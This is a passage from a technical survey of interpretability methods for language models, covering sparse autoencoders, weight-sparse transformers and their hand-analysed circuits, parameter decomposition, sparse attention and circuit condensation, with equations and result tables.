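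Many connections made sense. For example, latents for "business" and the names of countries connected to a latent for news about companies and countries. But many latents never activated, and reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer even when no connections were removed. One latent, which responds to capitalized words after "of", had 169 upstream connections. Most of these came from latents that respond to "of" in different contexts, although the later latent may only need a signal that the word was "of".

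### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary has many narrow latents instead of one broad one. Sparsity encourages this, just as it encourages one latent for red squares over separate latents for colour and shape. For example, a single elephant latent replaces two latents, one for animals and one for what distinguishes elephants. If the dictionary does this for every animal, it has no general latent for animals.

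If a later step in the model treats 50 kinds of animal alike, the circuit needs only one node and one edge for this information when there is a general animal latent. It needs 50 of each when that latent is split by kind of animal, although the model's computation is the same. The names in IOI are a different problem, because the circuit has to preserve which name it is and so can't replace the individual name latents with a general one.

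A narrow task distribution can hide the problem. If the prompts mention only elephants and cats, a mask can keep two latents, and the circuit will look small. But it would fail on prompts about lizards, even though the model handles them in the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues group similar latents in their diagrams. This makes them easier to read, but someone has to decide which latents belong together, and the underlying circuit still contains all of them. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce splitting by training small dictionaries inside larger ones, which encourages the small ones to learn broad features. But the problem may be more fundamental. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* cites Bushnaq's argument that a model may use both "animal" and "elephant" in different computations. A dictionary with a latent for each would count what they share twice when reconstructing the activation.

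### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Another option is to penalize connections while training the dictionaries, without a mask. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK autoencoders together, one on an MLP layer's input x and one on its output y. They minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

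where $J_{ij}$ is the slope of output latent i with respect to input latent j, and k is the number of latents active at once in each autoencoder. The matrix of these slopes is called the Jacobian. The third term encourages each output latent to depend strongly on only a few input latents.

Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents each have about a billion possible slopes between them per token. But with k = 32, only the slopes between active latents matter, and there are at most 1,024 of those, so training a pair takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

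In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The latents scored about as well as ordinary ones on automated tests of interpretability. When Farnik and colleagues applied the method to a copy of the model with random weights, the slopes were much less sparse, so the sparsity reflects something the model learned in training.

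To test whether the slopes also predict the effects of large changes, Farnik and colleagues lowered active input latents by 1, a large change given their median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly.

The method handles one MLP layer at a time, so it doesn't produce a circuit for the whole model. The slopes also become small without reaching zero, so someone who wants a circuit still has to choose a threshold. The strongest connections can also differ from token to token.

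### Estimating connections by regression

Learning a gate for every possible connection between two dictionaries of 32,000 latents would take about a billion gates. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimate the connections from recorded activations instead. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each prompt, without ablating anything, and then uses linear regression to predict the latents at a later point from those at an earlier one:

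$$\min_A\ \lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^{\top} Z_{\text{earlier}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |A_{ij}|$$

Each Z contains the latent activations on all the prompts. The second term pushes most of the coefficients in A to zero, and those that remain become the circuit's edges.

Yin and colleagues first tested CircuitLasso on model components instead of latents, using 16 small transformers with known circuits and one IOI case. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, of which about 81% were missing edges and the rest were extra edges. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged 2.98 errors but took three times as long.

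They then repeated the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. In Gemma 2 9B, their method took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the original, not counting the time people spent reading latents. Its accuracy was also higher, at 81.5% compared with 77.1%. This experiment used latents from a single layer, so it tests how well the method selects latents but not how well it finds connections.

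The connections are harder to trust because regression detects latents that vary together, whether or not one affects the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso found plausible connections between latents for words ending in "-self" across several layers, but it also connected a latent for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a "-self" latent in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences. Ablating the hunger latent and checking whether the "-self" latent changes would test the link directly, but testing every connection this way would take away the method's speed advantage.

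## Training models with sparse weights

In a dense model, every neuron is connected to every entry of the residual stream, and researchers have to work out which connections matter. Gao and colleagues instead train models in which most connections don't exist. A note by one of them, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives the main reason. If most weights are zero, researchers can treat the neurons and residual-stream entries themselves as the features. They can also be sure that the connections between these features are sparse and include no interference weights. Jacobian autoencoders have a similar aim, but their penalty only makes weak connections weaker, whereas a zero weight removes the connection.

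### Zeroing weights during training

The models closely follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, or channels. They were trained on Python code written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Ten billion tokens of this code are especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to see in small models, but they didn't test what happens without it, so some of the circuits' tidiness may come from the data.

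At each training step, the optimiser first updates all the weights. The program then keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, and the rule also covers the token embeddings and biases. Suppose a matrix is allowed two nonzero weights, currently 0.80 and −0.02. The update changes −0.02 to −0.01 and moves a third weight from 0 to 0.015. The program keeps 0.80 and 0.015 and sets the −0.01 to zero. Training can therefore replace one connection with another, whereas a pruning mask can only choose among the connections of a finished model.

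Training starts with a dense model. The permitted number of nonzero weights, L0, then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate must rise in proportion to 1/√L0, so it doubles when L0 falls to a quarter of its value. Without this adjustment, starting dense brought no benefit. Gao and colleagues also tried applying the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues to the weights, but these gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

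Some neurons stop activating during training. To reduce this, the program leaves each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. The rule raises the loss, and the team isn't sure it would use it again, because it may keep useless neurons active.

Besides limiting nonzero activations to one in four, the models include a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, or about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048. The table adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current one. It is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The table alone can't solve a task in which both prompts end with the same token, because it gives both the same scores.

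### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

To measure how simple the models' circuits are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. These are six of them:

| Choice | What determines the answer |
|---|---|
| Close a string with a single or double quotation mark | The mark that opened it |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | Whether the list is inside another list |
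| Follow a variable with `.add` or `+=` | Whether it started as a set or a string |
| Open a file to read or to write | The file's name |
| Continue with `in` or a colon | Whether the loop is a `for` or a `while` loop |
| Continue with a colon or a comma | Whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list |

At the target loss of 0.15, a pruned circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The researchers count the edges in each circuit and take the geometric mean across tasks, so that one large circuit doesn't dominate the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

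Circuits in a comparable dense model have roughly 16 times as many edges as these, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. However, this way of counting edges favours the sparse model. The mask removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If a circuit in a dense model keeps 20 channels and 10 neurons that read from them, the connections between them alone count as 200 edges, even if most of the weights are tiny. In a sparse model, most of those weights would be zero and so would not count.

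Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison by counting nodes, which avoids this problem. The models were much smaller, with two layers, and were trained on simple English stories. On two of three language tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two did, and the difference was smaller. So sparse training seems to reduce the number of nodes a task needs, though the reduction varies by task. Drori also found that some pruned circuits work differently from the unpruned model, which neither way of counting would reveal.

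The circuits that Gao and colleagues found are also necessary. Ablating a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, even though the circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the model's nodes.

### Capability, sparsity and width

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of parameters gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues found that they could improve both by making the model wider and keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

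Suppose a matrix connects 2,000 channels to 2,000 neurons with 100,000 nonzero weights, an average of 50 per neuron. Doubling the number of channels and neurons while keeping 100,000 nonzero weights lowers the average to 25, which makes each neuron easier to trace. The model also becomes more flexible, because training can place the weights in any of 16 million positions instead of 4 million.

By contrast, training for longer with the number of weights held fixed lowered the loss on the training distribution but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

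### Closing a string

Circuit size is a poor measure of whether a person can understand the circuit, so Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in two models by hand. They picked circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher's working day on each. They checked their description of each node by changing the node's activation.

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. The token embeddings put single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One neuron is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

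Much later in the model, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is nearly the same at every token. Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at the 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88. This output raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

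Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings on their prompts. To check whether the query is constant, they fixed it at a single value on the whole training distribution, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect on general text, but about 18% of that effect depends on how the query varies.

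They also found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, have the same meaning on ordinary code. In the best example, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. They chose this example because it was unusually clear.

### Counting brackets

In the second circuit, the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and one value channel in an attention head sums them. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight. The head therefore averages the bracket signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a single residual channel.

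Gao and colleagues call this average the list depth, but they describe the head as responding only to opening brackets, so the average measures how common those brackets are. In the task's prompts, deeper lists also have a higher proportion of opening brackets. For example, the average is 0.05 for a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens, and 0.15 for a nested list with three in 20 tokens, one for the outer list and two for its rows.

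A later head turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the average as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes nothing to the output. Suppose the sink has a score of 7, and each of the 20 tokens scores 2 in the flat list and 6 in the nested one. Together, the tokens get

$$\frac{20e^2}{20e^2 + e^7} = 12\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20e^6}{20e^6 + e^7} = 88\%$$

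of the attention. The average triples, but the head's output rises about sevenfold, and this output tells the model to close the list with two brackets.

This mechanism should fail when the density of opening brackets doesn't match the nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted two such failures and found both in the unpruned model:

- **Distractors.** A code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list makes the model predict two closing brackets. With two extra brackets in a 20-token prompt, the average would be 0.15, the same as for the nested list.
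- **Dilution.** A very long nested list makes the model predict only one closing bracket. With three opening brackets in 60 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, the same as for the short flat list.

Dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that dense models use a similar average, though long lists could cause errors for other reasons. Gao and colleagues also compared the loss on individual tokens and found that sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same ones. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models with different random seeds. But some tokens may be hard for any model, so this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than an error that researchers predicted from a circuit.

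### Tracking the type of a variable

The task for the third circuit depends on whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. The code contains either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and several lines later the model must follow `current` with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The type appears at the `set()` or `""` token, but the later use of the variable contains only its name. An attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the `set()` or `""` token. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, which matches the key at that token. The head therefore attends there and copies the type to the end of the prompt.

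Gao and colleagues only say that they believe the model works this way, and they describe the circuit as partially interpretable. They were also interested in whether someone could have found the three circuits without any task prompts, just by following the nonzero weights from node to node. That is easier when the components have few connections to the rest of the model:

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the model |
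|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Tracking a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, and the researchers are optimistic that a person could trace it this way. They think the other two circuits would be difficult to trace. The bracket circuit is also larger than it looks in the table, because the simplified description omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges.

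### How much superposition remains

The small circuits and readable nodes suggest that the sparse model has much less superposition than a dense one, but they don't measure it directly. Even randomly chosen nodes were somewhat interpretable. The residual stream's activations also became sparser as the weights did, although the training rule doesn't restrict the residual stream.

Some superposition remains, however. A concept often involves several nodes that also do other things, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. A little superposition may be useful to a model even when its weights are sparse, or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of latents in large sparse autoencoders.

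A simplified circuit can hide the remaining superposition. Suppose three nodes carry the same signal on a task's prompts, but each also represents something else on other text. A researcher could keep one, triple its activation and remove the other two. The circuit would still perform the task, and its diagram would show one node for one concept, although the model uses three nodes that each represent several concepts.

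Gao and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in the bracket circuit. They removed a second attention layer, which strengthens the depth signal, and scaled up the first layer's output to compensate. To check that this wasn't hiding superposition, they ran the model on ordinary code instead of the task's prompts and replaced the second layer's contribution with a linear function of the first layer's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so they concluded that the second layer is mostly redundant at this channel. The linear function still loses about a sixth of the second layer's effect, so the simplified circuit is only a close approximation.

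Another difficulty is that a node's strength may matter, and not only whether it is active. To test this, Gao and colleagues inserted a step function at every node in a circuit, so that each node could output only two values:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If ℓ is 0 and r is 2, an activation of 0.7 becomes 0 and one of 1.3 becomes 2. They chose starting values for ℓ and r that did the least damage, then gradually turned the original activations into steps while training these values. If the circuit still works, explaining a node fully only requires describing when it is high and when it is low.

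Many circuits still worked after this binarisation, but the results were noisy. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were generally easier to binarise. Models with more nonzero weights were too, even though their circuits were larger. A circuit may therefore be small partly because its nodes carry more information in how strongly they activate. Some nodes are understandable but can't be reduced to two values. For example, one channel in the bracket task has three levels, for text outside a list, in a single list and in a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes a head attend more to recent tokens.

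### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does on one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain individual weights across the full range of text a model was trained on. They covered only the weights of MLP layers and only the question of when a weight matters.

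Their program sets one weight to zero and measures how much the model's prediction changes at every token. It collects the places that account for 90% of the total change and shows them to a language model, with up to eight tokens on each side. The language model writes 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions that return true wherever the weight should matter. For one weight in the sparse Python model, the best description is that the current token is "import" or "from".

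To score a description, the program first keeps the weight only at tokens where the description is true, then only at tokens where it is false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the description is true raises the loss by 0.0001, those tokens account for 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only where the description is false raises the loss by 0.0008, those tokens account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on tokens, a description that is always true would get a perfect score.

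The study compared the Python model with Drori's sparse and dense story models and with Pythia-70M, another dense model. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the descriptions, then on new text, and finally when the average over ten new samples had to pass reliably:

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
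| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The 2026 ICML conference lists the study under an earlier title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, with shares of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those figures match the results on a single new sample. The strictest test gives lower shares for every model but a clearer contrast between sparse and dense models. The sparse story model's share is about six times the dense one's on that test, up from about twice on a single sample.

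The contrast arises partly because single weights have small effects in dense models. In the sparse models, many weights change the loss by at least 0.0001 when removed, and about a quarter of those passed the strictest test. Very few weights in the dense models have effects that large. If removing a weight changes almost nothing, random variation in the text can easily hide its effect. A low score may therefore mean either that the weight has no simple role or that its effect is too small to measure.

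The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Using a different one changed them by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as interpretable too, so they say that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. But a zero weight does nothing, so the 10% to 15% figure for nonzero weights is more informative.

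That figure may be too low, because most of the descriptions only test one token or its neighbours. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while the string is still open. The best description scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also use the previous eight tokens. Descriptions would probably still fail for a weight that depends on a whole sentence, or on whether a word refers to a person.

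Weights can also show structure that isn't visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, and the neuron adds their contributions. In the sparse story model, a neuron that detects verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has some input weights that activate it on those verbs and others that suppress it on similar words such as "thought" and "believed". These descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what the model does with the result, so they don't replace a circuit.

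### What sparse training costs

The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation applies to running a sparse model as well as training it. Part of the reason is that graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues report that these units on an Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the fast units spend most of their time multiplying by zero. When fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, it is faster to use the slower units and skip the zeros.

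Graphics processors also have a mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but it can at most double the speed. During training, the program also has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, before selecting which weights to keep, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The computation and memory needed for training therefore depend on the full size of the model, and the extra width that makes circuits smaller increases both.

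Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to considerably reduce the compute required, but they argue that models with scattered nonzero weights can never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. When they announced the work, they gave a more modest goal of building a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

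Even that would be a large step. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge. The researchers also say that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large at this level of detail, and that people may need automated tools to understand them. Daniel Kokotajlo asked under the announcement how the method would handle something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

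Later studies have used sparse training without showing that it works at a larger scale. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs. These models have the same depth and width as Gao and colleagues' usual models, but only 25% to 90% of their weights are zero. At 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain, which is near the point where interpretability became difficult. However, the study is about how the choice of method affects the circuits researchers find, and its artificial proofs are a much narrower kind of text than Python code.

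Another option is to keep the weights dense and make the activations much sparser. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token can pass on a signal. In an automated test, a language model described a neuron and then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

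Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing active neurons from 64 to 8 loses about as much performance as making the layers 2.3 times wider would gain. This is encouraging, but the estimate comes from small models trained on very simple text. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped their weight-sparse models, while too much worsened the tradeoff between capability and circuit size. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a neuron can be easy to describe and still have many connections.

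Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits. On 15 further prompts, a median of 12 neurons reproduced the model's prediction, and all but one prompt needed fewer than 50 neurons to reach 95% of the original probability. But each of these circuits explains a single prediction, and the attention heads stayed active. The string-closing circuit also has 12 nodes, but it includes the attention channels and works for every prompt in its task.

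## Making an existing model's circuits sparser

To explain an existing dense model, researchers can pair it with a sparse one, rewrite its weights in a sparser form, or train it further so that it relies on fewer parts. Each method finds the circuit in something at least slightly different from the original model, so researchers need evidence that the original works the same way. The methods vary widely in how much of this evidence they provide.

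### Bridges to a sparse model

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge's encoder f converts the dense model's residual stream into an estimate of the sparse model's, keeping only the largest entries. The decoder g converts in the other direction. A bridge is therefore a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the channels of the sparse model's residual stream.

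Training adds three terms to the usual loss for predicting the next token. The first makes the translations accurate:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\ h_i^{s}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\ h_i^{d}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{d}$ and $h_i^{s}$ are the residual streams of the dense and sparse models before layer i, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. The other two terms run part of one model and then switch to the other:

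$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\ S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\ D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big)$$

$S_i$ and $D_i$ run the sparse and dense models from layer i to the end, and $y^{d}$ is the dense model's prediction. These terms matter because a translation with a small error can still lose something that later layers depend on. In a model with four attention and four MLP layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each layer, but Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch models once.

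They tested the bridges on one four-layer dense model, pairing it with a different sparse model for each of two tasks. For each task, they pruned the sparse model to a circuit, picked one important channel by hand, and used the bridge to find the matching direction in the dense model. Suppose the channel's value is 2 in a double-quoted string and −2 in a single-quoted one. To make the dense model treat a double-quoted string as single-quoted, they would add −4 times that direction to its activations, or −2 times for a half-strength intervention.

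In the first experiment, the channel recorded the type of quotation mark. Changing it made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the second, the model had to write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The channel was strongly negative on lines that start with words such as `if` and `while` and so end in a colon. Setting the channel to its `while True` value on a prompt ending in `return True` made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

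These experiments show that two directions found through sparse circuits influence the dense model's answers in the expected way, but not that the dense model computes or uses this information through the same steps as the sparse circuit. Chughtai and Bushnaq's point about nearby directions applies here too. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Training a sparse partner for a leading model on all its data would be too expensive, so they suggest training one only on a narrow set of important texts, such as examples of deception or refusal.

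### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a model's weights as a sum of components so that each input needs only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which trains the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be usable a few at a time on any one input.

Later versions use components that each read one direction and write one direction. For a single weight matrix, the model then computes with

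$$W(x) = \sum_c g_c(x)\, u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where $u_c$ and $v_c$ are the component's two directions, and $g_c(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small additional network chooses for each input. With every $g_c$ at 1, the sum should equal the original matrix. A component that only helps to close strings would have a value near 1 inside a string and near 0 elsewhere. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turn down the apparently unneeded components by random amounts during training, so the output has to stay the same however much of them remains. VPD, a 2026 successor, applies the approach to language models.

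This approach partly addresses Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection to analysing activations in isolation, because the components come from the weights the model computes with. However, the network that chooses the components is not part of the circuit, so the circuit doesn't explain why a component is needed on one input and not on another.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a fixed set of components and make their connections sparse. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The values passed from A to B are the new nodes, called bottleneck units. Two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one because each unit can contribute to many more entries of W than it has nonzero entries of its own. For example, a unit that reads 10 inputs and writes to 10 outputs has 20 nonzero entries but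 contributes to 100 entries of W.

The method looks for the matrices that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K$$

where h is the input to the matrix on ordinary text and K is the number of nonzero entries allowed. It adjusts A while B stays fixed, then B while A stays fixed, and repeats. Using real activations directs the limited number of entries towards inputs that actually occur. A variant needs no text and fits W directly. It stays closer to the original weights, but damages the model's predictions more when the factors are very sparse.

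Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP layer. They compared their method with transcoders and a modified VPD at almost the same damage to the model's predictions:

| Replacement | Tokens of text used | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Transcoder with 3,072 latents | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder with 12,288 latents | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
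| Modified VPD | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

The original VPD could not match the others' loss even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues trained it to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's predictions. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well VPD works in the setting its developers intended.

They then ranked the units by their estimated effect on each of four tasks, including IOI, kept the top-ranked ones, and mean-ablated the rest. The sparse factors needed fewer edges than the other methods to reach the same level of sufficiency or necessity. The result also held for single matrices in Qwen models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters.

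But counting edges favours the sparse factors because each unit has fewer edges. In the GPT-2 matrix, a transcoder latent connects to 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, or 3,840 edges. With half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the factors have about 1,500 edges per unit on average. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also needed fewer units, which is better evidence than the edge count. But even ten average units would have about 15,000 edges, far too many to read as Gao and colleagues read their string-closing circuit. The rest of the model also kept running, so these circuits cover one step of the computation.

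Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated, and the loss rose to 3.90. Training the nonzero entries on another 16 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. On two of the four tasks, the two models had circuits of roughly similar size. The factorized model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks, but ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance on IOI and completing Python documentation.

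The comparison puts sparse training at a disadvantage. About 68% of the baseline's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and its circuits could include only MLP neurons. IOI depends heavily on attention heads, so it isn't surprising that ablating MLP neurons had little effect. The factorized model may compute some things differently from GPT-2, because its final training rewarded correct predictions of the next word rather than agreement with GPT-2. Yan and colleagues add that the factors aren't unique and can change with the text, starting values and number of entries allowed.

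### Making attention sparse

Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection between two tokens in every attention head. The gate is open with probability

$$P(\text{open}) = \sigma(q \cdot k)$$

where q is the receiving token's query and k is the supplying token's key. A match of 2 opens the gate 88% of the time, while a match of −6 opens it only 0.25% of the time. A closed gate passes on nothing.

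Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target. The method puts more weight on good predictions when the loss is too high and closes more gates when it is below the target. GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention connections, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

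To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked the heads or connections by their individual effects and kept the top ones until they accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, this took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. On IOI and similar tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The count of heads is more informative, because the sparse models have more than 200 times fewer connections overall, so a circuit with fewer connections doesn't necessarily mean that the task has become more concentrated.

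Sparse attention also helps identify which heads carry the effect of one latent on another, which attribution graphs don't show. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues looked at how latents for "large" raise the logit of "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these heads depended on latents for both "opposite" and "large". This agrees with an earlier analysis by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, and the agreement is some evidence that the extra training didn't create the mechanism.

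### Training a model to use a smaller circuit

The sparse attention method applies the same sparsity pressure to all text. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead concentrates the computation for one chosen task into fewer edges between attention heads, MLP layers and the output. The original weights stay frozen, but an adapter, a small set of added weights, can change what the model computes.

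The method starts with every edge in place. In each round, it ranks the edges by integrated gradients, cuts the weakest 30%, and trains the adapter so that the pruned model's predictions match the original's. Removed edges carry activations from a prompt with a different answer. The method keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Perplexity measures prediction error and grows exponentially with the loss. If a round exceeds either limit, the method restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

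Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those found by integrated gradients without retraining in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. To check that the circuits were also necessary, he removed each one and left the rest of the model running, then did the same with an equal number of random edges:

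| Task | Times smaller | Accuracy, intact model | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeating a sequence | 18.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Guessing on IOI gives an accuracy of 0.50, so removing its circuit eliminated the ability.

Most of the reduction came from changing the weights, since the same search without an adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Pruning gradually also helped: for circuits of at most 16 edges, it gave a median accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for cutting straight to the final size and then training the adapter. The advantage over existing methods may be smaller than it looks, because the main comparisons without retraining used methods that rank edges or test them one at a time. They did not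 include a learned mask such as Edge Pruning, which often finds smaller circuits.

Some of the condensed circuits were small enough to test every possible subset of their edges. Of 19 such circuits, 11 were exactly minimal. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. Circuits from ordinary searches are almost always too large for this check.

### Is it still the original model's circuit?

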